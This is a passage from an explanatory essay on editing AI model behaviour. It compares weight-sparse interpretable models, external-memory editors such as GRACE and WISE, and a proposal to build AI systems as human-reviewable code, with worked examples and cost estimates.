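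Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held, training a sparse model as capable as Llama 3.3 70B would cost $1.4 billion to $14 billion at the $2 per GPU hour assumed earlier. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in their small models, the circuits for harder tasks included parts that also did other things.

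A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model with 70 million weights. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an editor who understands its role in one circuit still has to check the others. Researchers can also use parameter decomposition to look for similarly simple parts in ordinary networks after training, without having to train a sparse model.

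### Keeping changes outside the network

Editing methods that use an external memory work much like a wrapper around an unreadable program. They leave the original weights unchanged, store each change separately, and check for each query whether a stored change applies.

SERAC makes this decision with a small trained network called a scope classifier. As *WISE* (2024) explains, a second small network, the counterfactual model, answers questions within the scope of an edit. The original model answers the rest.

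GRACE uses distance instead. *HoReN* (2026) describes its memory as a table of entries, each with a stored activation vector k from one layer, a replacement vector v, and a radius r. If the model's activation vector at that layer is h, GRACE substitutes v whenever

‖h − k‖ ≤ r,

and otherwise lets the model run as usual.

Suppose the entry for the Space Needle has k = (1, 0) and r = 0.5. A reworded question about the tower produces the vector (0.7, 0.6), which is 0.67 from k, so GRACE doesn't apply the edit and the model answers "Seattle". A question about a different tower produces (0.8, 0.3), which is only 0.36 from k, so GRACE wrongly applies the edit. No radius would get both right, because the unrelated question is closer. GRACE's accuracy depends on how well distances between the layer's vectors reflect which questions are alike, and the network was not trained to make them suitable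 for this purpose.

WISE makes a second copy of one weight matrix, W, and writes all the edits into the copy, W′. For each token, it measures how strongly the token's key, k, activates the difference between the two,

‖(W′ − W)k‖,

and uses the copy if the result is above a threshold. For a simple rank-one edit, this number is the overlap between k and the edited key, multiplied by the size of the edit. WISE would then have the same trouble as ROME in telling a reworded question from one about something similar. As edits accumulate, their contributions can also add up and push unrelated tokens over the threshold. To limit this, WISE trains groups of edits on different random parts of the copy and then merges them.

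*WISE* rates its own method as good on success rate, generality and locality, and GRACE as good on all but generality. But both editors did poorly in Yang and colleagues' realistic test, where GRACE often failed to recognise an edited question. *MindBridge* (2025) notes that GRACE also generalises worse as the number of edits grows. REPAIR, a successor to WISE, adds feedback to the same side memory.

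A better similarity measure would not solve the whole problem. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, it should also change the answer to a question about where the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is, even if the question doesn't name the tower, but not the answer to a question about who designed the Space Needle. The editor would have to infer the edit's consequences to determine whether it applies, which is the reasoning the edited model was supposed to do. Systems that look up facts as text also have to select which ones are relevant, but a model can ignore an irrelevant passage in its prompt, whereas GRACE overwrites the model's activations.

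External memory leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when no stored edit applies, and an owner can undo a GRACE edit by deleting its entry. However, the system must check every query, and it needs storage that grows with the number of edits or, in the case of WISE, an extra copy of one matrix. Because the old knowledge stays in the original weights, this design cannot remove dangerous information from a model that others can download. Researchers have tested these editors on released models such as Llama-3-8B, so model size is less of an obstacle here than deciding which queries each edit should apply to.

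### Writing the system as code

A developer could also avoid large trained networks. In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed an approach called constructability, in which language models write an AI system as ordinary code. People, other models and automatic tests check each proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Early versions would still use small networks for narrow tasks such as recognising a shape.

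Editing such a system would be ordinary programming. Segerie and Gédéon compare their idea to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing functions for itself. In their version, developers would review all the functions before releasing the agent and delete any dangerous ones, such as a function for fighting humans.

Code may not be able to match a trained network. The main example offered to show that it can is the chess program Stockfish, which already played better than any human before it adopted a neural network in 2020. Over its first ten major versions, its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rose from 2748 to 3528, while the program stayed at about 14,000 lines. With a gap that size, the newer version should take about 99% of the points against the older one. This shows that a program can improve greatly without growing. But chess has exact rules and a clear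 winner, so the developers could test every change by playing thousands of games. The adoption of a neural network also suggests that the approach had limits even in chess.

Segerie and Gédéon built a small prototype to recognise photographs of one type of flower, mostly daisies. A large existing network first divided each picture into segments. Small networks then detected petals and the disk in the middle, and another combined their results to detect flower heads with 85% accuracy. The complete system classified 76% of the pictures correctly, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of roughly similar size. Half the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%.

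The prototype shows that a recogniser can partly be assembled from named components. It is weaker evidence for readable code, since the components are themselves trained networks. The researchers also had to sort the training segments by hand because the language models they tried were too unreliable. Current models might do better, but a flower detector is much simpler than a chatbot.

A more serious objection is that code able to match a large network might be as unreadable as the network. There is a hint of this in the prototype, whose list of visual parts, written by a language model, kept growing as it processed more pictures. Segerie and Gédéon hope that a model could regularly tidy up the list. They also argue that human knowledge is finite. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would have about 10 million concepts, which would take 100 million lines of code at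 10 lines each. By their count, Apple's macOS is already that long.

Writing 100 million lines of code no longer seems out of reach. At the Bun port's cost of about 31 cents a line, it would cost about $31 million. New code would probably cost more than a port, because somebody first has to work out what each concept should do, and nobody knows that for concepts like "flattery".

Reading the estimated 100 million lines would take one reviewer about 70 years, at a line every five seconds for eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A company could split the work among 70 people and finish in a year, but each would have read only a small part. Even in a program less than a hundredth of that size, the Bun port broke 19 behaviours. Good names and separate functions would still make it easier to find where to make an edit than it is in a network, but the owner would depend on tests to find out what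 else the edit had changed.
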